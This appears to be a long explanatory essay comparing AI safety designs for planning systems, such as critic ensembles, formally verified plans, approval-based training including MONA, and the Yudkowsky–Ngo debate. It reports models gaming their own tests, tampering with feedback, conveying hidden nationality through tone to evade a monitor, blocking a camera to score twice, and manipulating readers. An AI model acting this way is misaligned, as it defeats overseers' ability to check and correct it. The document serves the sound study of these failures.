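Suppose the water utility's board asks three generators from different developers for plans to replace the pumping station, and they return 90. A forecaster estimates the chances of success and supply failure for each plan. One critic checks the hydraulics, another checks the contracts, and a third looks for any way a plan could hurt someone. The third critic finds that the bypass main in plan C could contaminate the water, a risk missing from the board's table. The board chooses plan B but funds only the first pump, with a limit of ten weeks and £300,000. The purchasing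 agent can't spend more than that. A separate inspection system then reports on cost and water pressure before the board votes on the second pump. If the first replacement goes badly, the utility has committed to only a quarter of the plan.

### Shared errors and cooperation

The critics are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of the three misses a serious flaw one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same flaw one time in 1,000. But all three may share much of their training text. If models trained on that text cannot detect 5 per cent of serious flaws, all three critics will miss about one flaw in 20, even though each still misses only one in ten. Adding ten more critics of the same kind would barely reduce that rate.

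The board could reduce this problem by using checks that fail for different reasons, such as a hydraulic simulator or an engineer's visit. It could also measure how much the critics' blind spots overlap by planting known flaws in test plans. Of 200 planted flaws, an average of about 0.2 would get past every critic if the critics were independent, compared with about ten if they had the shared blind spot. But the test covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, and the testers may share the most dangerous blind spots.

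The systems might also cooperate against the board. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that deliberate diversity could almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with one another. This is plausible for systems with different developers, training and tasks, but a board that buys three copies of the same model gets none of that diversity. The worry is also no longer hypothetical, since in September 2026 Bengio described agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

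The generator and the critics can also end up cooperating without planning to. If the utility rewards them all whenever the board approves a plan, training will push them all towards plans that look good to the board. Rewarding critics for flaws that inspectors later confirm would separate their interests from the generator's. But even critics rewarded this way add little if one generator does nearly all the difficult thinking and they can't follow its work.

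Drexler didn't claim that an open agency would deal with every dangerous AI. Other people could still build a unitary agent. He wrote that safety would require systems that collectively make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and he thought this might need a degree of human coordination that is hard to reach.

### A specification and a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rely on proof, whereas Drexler relies on critics. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, and Bengio was among his co-authors. They argued that testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

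The guaranteed safe AI approach has three components. The first is a mathematical world model. The second is a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output such as a plan, meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the specification always holds. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of breaking it, and a still weaker one is an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation.

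None of this requires people to trust the plan generator. A machine can search for a proof in ways that nobody understands, and people can still rely on the result because a small, separate program can check each step. They do have to trust the checking program, the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator comes near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. One system can combine these kinds, using a rigorous model of its machinery and a looser one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every one. A larger set makes the guarantee safer,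 but fewer plans will pass.

For the pumping station, the board might require that the works have at most a 0.08 chance of causing a supply failure. Engineers write a world model covering the pumps, the reservoir and household demand, and they allow demand to take any value between 10 and 18 million litres a day. Plan B takes one of the four pumps out of service at a time. Suppose any two pumps can meet the highest demand, so supply can fail only if two of the remaining three break in the same month. If the chance of that under the model is at most 0.003 a month, the chance over 24 months is at most 24 × 0.003 = 0.072, and plan B passes. This argument covers every history that the model allows, whereas the roll-outs described earlier sampled only 1,000. Plan C has a 0.15 chance of supply failure, so it has no valid proof and can't run.

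### Permission given once

In the open agency, the board votes on plan B and again on each pump. With a specification, the board votes on the world model and the limit of 0.08 before anyone has written a plan, and afterwards any plan with a valid proof may run. If the contractors change the schedule after month three, they need a new proof but not a new vote. This makes replanning under human permission much less difficult. It would also allow a machine to adjust valves from second to second, since the board could not approve each adjustment individually.

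The board gives up some judgement in return. If it weighs a supply failure at 500 points, it prefers plan A, with its 0.02 risk, to plan B. But both plans pass the specification, and a generator told to minimise cost could choose a third plan with a risk of 0.079. Lowering the limit to 0.03 would exclude plan B, but also any plan with a risk of 0.031, however large its benefits. The board could write its whole scoring formula into the specification, but it would then have to settle every trade-off in advance.

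Omissions from the specification are more serious. It covers only interruptions to supply, so a plan that kept contaminated water flowing would pass. In the open agency, a critic could have noticed this before the vote, but here somebody has to think of it while writing the specification or notice it after the works have begun.

### When the world model is wrong

A valid proof can still mislead the board, because it applies to the world model and not to the real district where the contractors work. To allow for this, Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven to meet its specification over n steps should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the utility's model has a 0.002 chance of being wrong in any month, the chance that it is right for all 24 months is about 0.953. The guaranteed limit on the probability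 of supply failure then rises from 0.072 to about 0.119, and plan B no longer passes. To keep the limit below 0.08, the chance of an error would have to be about one in 3,000 each month, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that for household demand or a contractor's behaviour.

Some critics doubt that anyone could model the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them visible. Both replies are reasonable, but a model can include only the kinds of uncertainty its builders recognise.

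They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, spread across parameters that nobody can audit, and the verifier needs a model that people have good reason to trust.

Monitoring can catch some errors while a plan is running. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for an ARIA programme of the same name, proposes checking whether new observations still fit the model and having a backup controller ready. If demand reached 19 million litres a day, the utility would know that its proof no longer applied. It would still need a way to stop the plan safely, which may be difficult while a pump is disassembled.

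### Writing the specification

Writing a complete specification might be as hard as solving the original problem of giving an AI the right goals. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Bengio and colleagues concede a similar difficulty in defining harm for their guardrail.

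Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most uses don't need a complete specification. Engineers already write formal requirements for collision avoidance in robots and for medical-device software. Only the top level of their scale, a specification of everything people might want in all contexts, amounts to the original problem. A partial specification works well for pumps, where the serious hazards are fairly well known, and much less well for a general assistant. One intermediate option uses a neural network to recognise concepts that are hard to define, such as contamination, but the proof then depends on whether that network is right.

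Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In her thesis, she therefore calls for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Such a tool might show the utility's board a plan that meets the supply limit but delivers brown water. She also treats the choice of acceptable risk as a social problem, and asks how the people affected could deliberate over it. The households that the utility supplies, for example, might not choose 0.08 as the acceptable risk.

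### What ARIA built

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) promised to prototype a toolkit of safety measures that could channel the abilities of any frontier AI. The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, the necessary machine learning (which a non-profit would receive £18 million to develop), and applications in which a "gatekeeper" would supply guarantees. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for applications. One of them planned to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

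ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. These reasons concern the pace and politics of AI, not whether a gatekeeper for physical plans would work.

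The programme has so far produced mostly theory and modelling tools. By August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, which were meant to define common languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A year earlier, the Topos Institute demonstrated CatColab, its software for building models, at a programme meeting (*Safeguarded AI Meeting*, 2025). The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. In *Safeguarded AI*, its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), writes that HASH is working with companies to test and deploy such tools, though this is a funded company's account of its own work.

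ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, explains that software suits formal proof because an attack through a network has to exploit how code runs on hardware, which engineers can in principle describe completely. The main obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI may greatly reduce this labour. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications that the call cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus/Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The models were given the specifications, so these figures don't measure how hard specifications are to write.

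According to the call, a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks, so an independent team is to try to break each verified system in every eight-week cycle. ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. The firewall could protect the utility's pump controls from intruders, but it wouldn't determine whether the board should approve plan B. Ammann's thesis lists water operations and construction scheduling among possible later applications, but ARIA has not reported a verifier that approves plans in either field.

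## The view that human approval should guide training step by step

An open agency or a proof checker examines a plan after a machine has produced it. Other researchers want to apply human judgement earlier, during training, so that the system never learns to prefer plans people would reject. In their designs, people supply the long-range foresight by judging where each step is likely to lead, and training rewards the system for steps they rate well.

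### Approval in place of a goal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains his worry that if machines as smart as people pursued their own objectives, those objectives might shape the future as much as human ones. In his alternative, the agent takes whichever action its human operator would rate highest on reflection. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines this more formally.

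Suppose the water utility puts an agent in charge of pump maintenance. A goal-directed agent would receive a formula, perhaps covering costs and outages over ten years, and search for actions that maximise it. It might sacrifice water quality if the formula left that out. An approval-directed agent considers what it could do today, such as ordering a bearing or closing a valve, and takes the action it expects the chief engineer to rate highest. The engineer considers the later consequences. She might rate ordering the bearing highly because she expects the old one to fail in winter, and she would give a low rating to any action she could see would lead to dirty water.

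Developers can train such an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning software by using the engineer's rating as the reward and ignoring all later rewards. Researchers call this myopic optimisation. The agent can still behave in far-sighted ways, because the rating already reflects her view of the future. But training an agent on ratings may teach it to corrupt them.

### Asking about one action and taking another

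In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address this problem, starting from a scheme they consider impractical. The agent describes each action and waits for a supervisor to rate it before acting, so the action can't corrupt its own rating. The supervisor could also block actions with low ratings, which would make her an authoriser. However, the scheme requires her to attend to every step.

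Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the waiting. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose one possible action, resetting the rating software, adds 100 points to the next rating. If the agent always asked about the action it had just taken, resets would get the extra points and training would favour them. If the action it asks about is drawn separately from the action it takes, the points go to whichever action it asks about. On average, every action gains the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

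Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(*k*) its true rating, and *c* the corruption that the executed action causes. The average training update is E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)], where ∇log π(*k*) is the parameter change that makes *k* more probable. Because *c* and *k* are independent, the corruption contributes E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one.

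Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with the feedback by pushing a block. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true return. The reference agent learned from feedback that it could not corrupt.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
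|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval alone. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to the reference agent's. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

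The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were far better than a person's would be. The proof also assumes that corruption raises every rating by the same amount. This assumption fails if an action raises only its own rating. For example, an agent might send the engineer emails persuading her that sending such emails is a good idea. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

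### Reward hacking over several steps

Tampering is one form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five practical research problems. Developers usually deal with it by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, which works only while they can still recognise such behaviour.

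Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), for cases where people can't detect that an AI's behavior is undesired. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that total but insufficient on their own. Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because an early step can disable the check that would have exposed a later one.

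Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what they count when choosing an action *aᵢ* in state *sᵢ*:

ordinary: maximise r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

MONA: maximise rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In the first line, *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum runs to the end of the episode. In the second line, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. MONA replaces all later rewards with that estimate.

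Suppose the utility trains an agent to manage repairs and rewards it at the end according to the pressure that loggers record around the district. In its first step, the agent can leave the loggers alone or move them next to the pumps, where pressure stays high even when households have no water. The engineer doesn't recognise the trick, but she sees little point in moving the loggers and gives the move a lower rating. With invented numbers and γ equal to 1:

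| First step | Approval now | Reward later | Total for ordinary training | Total for MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the loggers | 5 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Move the loggers | 2 | 90 | 92 | 2 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to move the loggers, even though the engineer's rating counts towards the reward, because the later reward outweighs her doubts. Under MONA the 90 points never count towards the first step, so the agent learns to leave the loggers where they are. If the agent gave a plausible reason for moving them and she rated the move at 6, MONA would teach it to move them. The same rule applies to useful preparation, such as buying a spare motor that will prevent a failure in month 14. The agent gets no reward for preventing the failure, so it learns to buy the motor only if the engineer recognises its value beforehand.

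Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a version of this. An agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could raise the total it is optimising. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas MONA limits the incentive to the current state, reward and approval. Because approval is included, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other methods.

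### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first step.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate language model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The dataset had 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems.

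After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward but did worse on independent tests. The researchers had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

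Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, objected in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, that MONA gives the model no reason to write good tests if the first step is rewarded only for correctness, because ten trivial tests are as correct as ten good ones. Lindner answered that the rating model probably favoured fuller tests without being told to, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought this preference was realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten identical tests odd. The comparison still shows that passing the later reward back causes the cheating, since both methods used the same rating model. But MONA only removes that incentive to cheat, so the model's reason to take a good first step has to come from the overseer's rating or its existing habits.

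The second experiment tested whether a model would hide its reasoning. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that every Welsh applicant should be accepted and every English applicant rejected. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

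The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher and received almost no penalty from the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised her finances when the application said she was Welsh and warned about her small disposable income when the application said she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

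In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, so the monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything, but it did fail to catch a model that was using nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a longer task in a much simpler world. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one falling in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. An agent that optimized only for the current step never learned to do this, and blocking became more common as the researchers had agents optimize over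 more future steps. The researchers also started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced that policy with the intended one. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't only keep an agent from discovering the trick.

### Where the approval comes from

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already performed the task perfectly, something no real overseer has. Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable, but they could still find a planning horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

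Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one. He first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. In that data, neural-network agents blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training, and in none after MONA. The MONA agents did what the designers intended 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures confirm the published difference, but Heath did not repeat the full training runs.

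He then trained two simple classifiers, one to estimate the probability of the intended behaviour and one to estimate the probability of hacking, and used the difference between the two estimates as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the hacking back.

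Learned approval is at least still a judgement made in advance, but Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they passed each summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learns, and rewarded the summary according to that model's decision. The hacking returned, and the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone tipped the frozen model towards the profitable answer. Training was still myopic, but the approval now let the later outcome affect the reward.

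They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. In the safest version they describe, the overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the job herself. A looser version lets her approve any step whose usefulness she can see, even if she couldn't have completed the plan. At the other extreme, she rewards the step according to its actual outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect safety to fall and measured performance to rise as approval depends more on outcomes, but neither they nor Heath have tested the whole range.

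### What human foresight costs

MONA prevents a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later called it brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly, so MONA would probably never have taught it. At the utility, an agent might discover an odd pattern of valve movements that halves the wear on the pumps. If the engineer couldn't see why it worked, training would not reinforce the pattern.

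Farquhar and colleagues reply that this drawback comes with the protection. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When a reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a discovery or might be exploiting an error in the reward, and people can't reliably tell which. MONA gives up both the discoveries and the exploits. The researchers think today's systems are weak enough that developers should watch for reward hacking and fix it, so they recommend MONA only for future systems whose failures people can no longer detect.

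They also argue that MONA can exceed human performance, because people often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. Suppose the engineer could accurately estimate how well the project would go if the agent took a given step and she then finished the job her own way. An agent that always took the step with the best estimate would do at least as well as she would, on average, and could do better by considering hundreds of steps that had not occurred to her. Farquhar and colleagues prove this, but the result depends on accurate estimates. Overseers could improve their estimates by commissioning research or running a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

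Poor foresight can also lead people to approve too much. Filan raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, *Arguments against myopic training*. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a reader rates the first paragraph by imagining where the book will go. If the reader imagines a book that sells well but doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, the rating rewards the first step of a long manipulative plan. Earlier in the interview, Lindner had conceded that a superhuman system might make a bad strategy look good, but he expected the strategies a system found by default to usually look worse to people than ones they understood. His expectation is more convincing for moving loggers than for writing, where a system can learn directly what pleases a reader.

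Farquhar and colleagues also don't claim that MONA rules out multi-step hacking. An agent can still find a hack by luck if the hack's first step looks good, and a model may already have undesirable tendencies from earlier training.

### A human forecast or a machine forecast

The utility's board could use a forecaster to get around the limit on unfamiliar strategies. If the forecaster estimated a 0.02 chance of supply failure from the odd valve pattern, the board could permit the pattern without understanding why it worked. The board would then depend on the forecaster's honesty and accuracy, whereas MONA depends on the engineer's understanding.

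The two designs also use human judgement at different times. A board's permission covers one plan, whereas approval during training changes what the agent tends to do afterwards. Once the utility deploys the agent, it may act without asking anyone, even in situations unlike those in training, where nobody has approved what it does. MONA also rewards immediate results, unlike consequence-invariant training. The utility could therefore train a plan generator with MONA and still require a vote on each plan, though the vote would add less protection if the same engineer advised the board and missed the same flaws.

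Combining the designs by having a machine forecaster supply the approval is risky, even though the forecaster might predict further ahead than the engineer. Farquhar and colleagues describe the danger using their loan task. If the overseer asked a prediction market how much reward a summary would earn, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it scored well. An honest forecaster would cause the same problem if the utility asked it only about recorded pressure. It could correctly predict that moving the loggers would raise the readings, and training would reward the move. The engineer would need to think, before training began, to ask how many households would actually lose water.

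## The view that a strong planner is dangerous even if it only writes plans

Most of the designs described so far prevent the system that makes the plans from acting on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that this restriction alone removes little of the danger. He first argued this in 2012, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, his answer to Karnofsky's proposal for AI that only makes recommendations. He returned to it in September 2021, when he and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, debated the difficulty of aligning AI in two written sessions. Yudkowsky claimed that developers won't get a safe plan-writer by default and may not have time to learn how to build one, though he didn't claim that building one is impossible.

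### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Plans that achieve a hard goal are rare among all the plans one could write down, so someone or something has to search for them.
2. A search returns whichever plan scores best by its criterion.
3. Some of the best-scoring plans succeed partly through effects that nobody asked about.
4. People often can't find those effects by reading the plan.
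5. A person who permits such a plan becomes its executor, and the effects follow just as they would if the planner had acted itself.

Karnofsky sketched a tool that scores every possible action. Yudkowsky pointed out that no planner can do this on a hard problem, so its answer depends on which plans its search method finds easily as well as on how it scores them. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on such work would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, which takes far more ability than looking up a route.

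The water utility example shows how a high score can depend on an unwanted effect. Suppose the board asks a machine for the plan most likely to restore full capacity within two years and within budget, and the machine finds one with a 0.97 chance of success. The chance is that high because the plan draws water through an old pipe from the next district, where a hospital loses pressure at night. The forecast of 0.97 is correct, and so is a low forecast for supply failure in the board's own district, but nobody asked for a forecast of the plan's effect on the hospital.

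A plan can cause harm through the reader's reaction to it. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers, with 99.999 per cent reliability, that the patient will soon die of it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The machine chose its answer for the reaction it would cause, and a rule requiring accurate answers would not prevent that.

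People may not be able to tell that a plan is dangerous by reading it. If someone asks a chess computer why a pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm by reading it that the protein will fold as promised. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discusses a more extreme case, in which a machine writes megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place. Yudkowsky said no human could check what all those instructions were supposed to do. He had already asked Ngo why it should matter whether a system sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

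### Planners with goals and selection without them

This argument covers two dangers that need different remedies. In the first, the planner has a goal of its own and writes plans that serve it. A planner with the goal of gaining computing power might give the utility a good plan for its pumps that also required a large new data centre. It would have a reason to slip the same item into many plans and to justify it convincingly each time.

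In the other version of the argument, no part of the system wants anything. The program selected the plan that drains the hospital's water because it scored highest, and that program might be a simple loop. Yudkowsky has tried to convey this by asking people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine's outputs will reflect that fact.

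Nate Soares, who moderated the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, applied the argument to the plan itself. He described a business plan that would make almost anyone who followed it rich. To work in so many circumstances, it must contain ways of overcoming rivals, bad luck and other obstacles, regardless of how the planner works internally. Its owners would want the plan to keep working when a rival interferes but stop when they change their minds, a combination Soares thought was unnatural. He also said that a machine and a person who revise a plan together as they go are, in this sense, still carrying out a plan.

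Yudkowsky doesn't divide the danger in two. When Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised him as warning of dangerous optimisation even without an agent that wanted the goal, Yudkowsky called that notion confused and said he would rather avoid the word "agent". The distinction is still useful, because a developer could remove a planner's goals and leave the selection unchanged.

Ngo's most careful proposal is a planner that receives a description of a situation, which need not be real, and writes a plan that would achieve a given goal there. It reasons about consequences to solve the problem, but doesn't choose its words for their effect on whoever reads them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system is coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce it, just as evolution selected people for having descendants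 without making them care only about that. He also argued that a plan that would kill its operators in an imagined situation might kill them in the real one. And if someone gives the planner an accurate description of the real world, it becomes a planner for the real world without any change to the system.

That last argument is convincing about selection but less so about goals. If the board describes its own district and asks for the plan with the best chance of success, it may well get the one that drains the hospital's water. But a planner with no goals for the real world would have no reason to add the data centre.

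The designs described earlier differ in which danger they address:

- Karnofsky's map software answers the worry about a planner with goals but not the worry about selection, because it still reports whatever scores best.
- Scientist AI also mainly addresses goals. Even with a disinterested forecaster, any code that ranks plans by their forecasts still selects among them, and the guardrail wouldn't check for harm to the hospital unless the designers had thought of it.
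- In Drexler's open agency, a planner's private goal has to get past critics built by other people. One of the critics might also notice the hospital. But a generator that submits 10,000 plans and keeps those that pass is in effect searching for plans the critics can't fault.
- A proof checker treats a plan the same way whatever produced it, so it addresses both dangers as far as its specification reaches. The utility's specification doesn't mention the next district.
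- MONA limits selection most directly, because training never reinforces a step for later benefits that the overseer didn't foresee. It gives less protection against goals that the model had already acquired.

### Inspecting the plan before running it

Karnofsky answered in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He used AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, to make the disagreement precise. Karnofsky's program would compute AIXI's best policy but contain no code for carrying it out. It would print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would keep adjusting the program until the policy looked safe and useful, and then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had reliably produced good policies. Karnofsky thought that learning from such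 experiments was better than working out a complete theory of safety first.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could represent the world in any form, so a reader might not understand a printout of its policy. Questions about what a plan will do to something would also be harder to answer than they look, because the person asking wants to hear about the effects that matter. He imagined a plan that frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A machine without information that people value music might leave this out of its answer, and a list of every effect would never end.

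Karnofsky countered that programmers had overcome such difficulties many times. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route that drivers can judge even though they couldn't make sense of the calculations behind it. Yudkowsky thought a better comparison was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good tools for doing so.

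Large neural networks are more like the film recommender than the map. Karnofsky's procedure could still catch many bad plans, but adjusting a program until its output looks safe is also a form of search. Suppose the utility's engineers reject 30 plans for flaws they can see and accept the thirty-first. If they corrected the cause of each flaw, the last plan is probably better than the first. If they only asked for another plan, they have selected one whose flaws they can't see.

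Yudkowsky left open the possibility that human approval achieves something. He wrote that he had thought a lot about what people gain by approving a machine's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

### Planners that mostly think about the task

Ngo conceded to Yudkowsky that no fundamental line separates solving a problem from manipulating the people who will carry out the solution. But he suggested that developers might train a planner to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the task and 1 per cent on influencing its readers, for example by letting it output only short, high-level plans. He argued that people want power partly because evolution rewarded them for seeking it, and that training on mathematics or science would reward power-seeking much less. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later statement of his case, begins with the observation that AI had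 met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

Yudkowsky answered that if a system designing nanomachines spent even 1 per cent of its thinking on how to kill its operators, it would be lethal. He also thought that short plans offered little protection, because the danger comes from how hard the planner has to work to find the plan. "Go save the world" is a short plan, but it is safe only because it gives no help. He compared Ngo's planner to a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. Someone could build such a system in principle, but the first system to learn to drive red cars would almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too.

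Ngo then proposed that developers measure how much extra reward an AI that designs nanotechnology would earn by learning to model people, compared with getting better at nanotechnology. If the extra reward was very small, training would do little to teach it manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never rewarded anyone for building nuclear power plants, yet people can build them because abilities that helped their ancestors make hand axes and outwit one another turned out to be general. This is a good reason to expect that a strong planner could manipulate people. Whether its plans would do so also depends on what the search rewards, which Ngo's measurement addresses more directly.

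Shah thought withholding execution was worthwhile even if it didn't solve the problem. He told Yudkowsky that a plan people carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to realise where it is leading. He thought there was a real chance that withholding execution would keep people safe up to the level of AI ability they needed. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought any plan powerful enough to save the world would already be dangerous in human hands.

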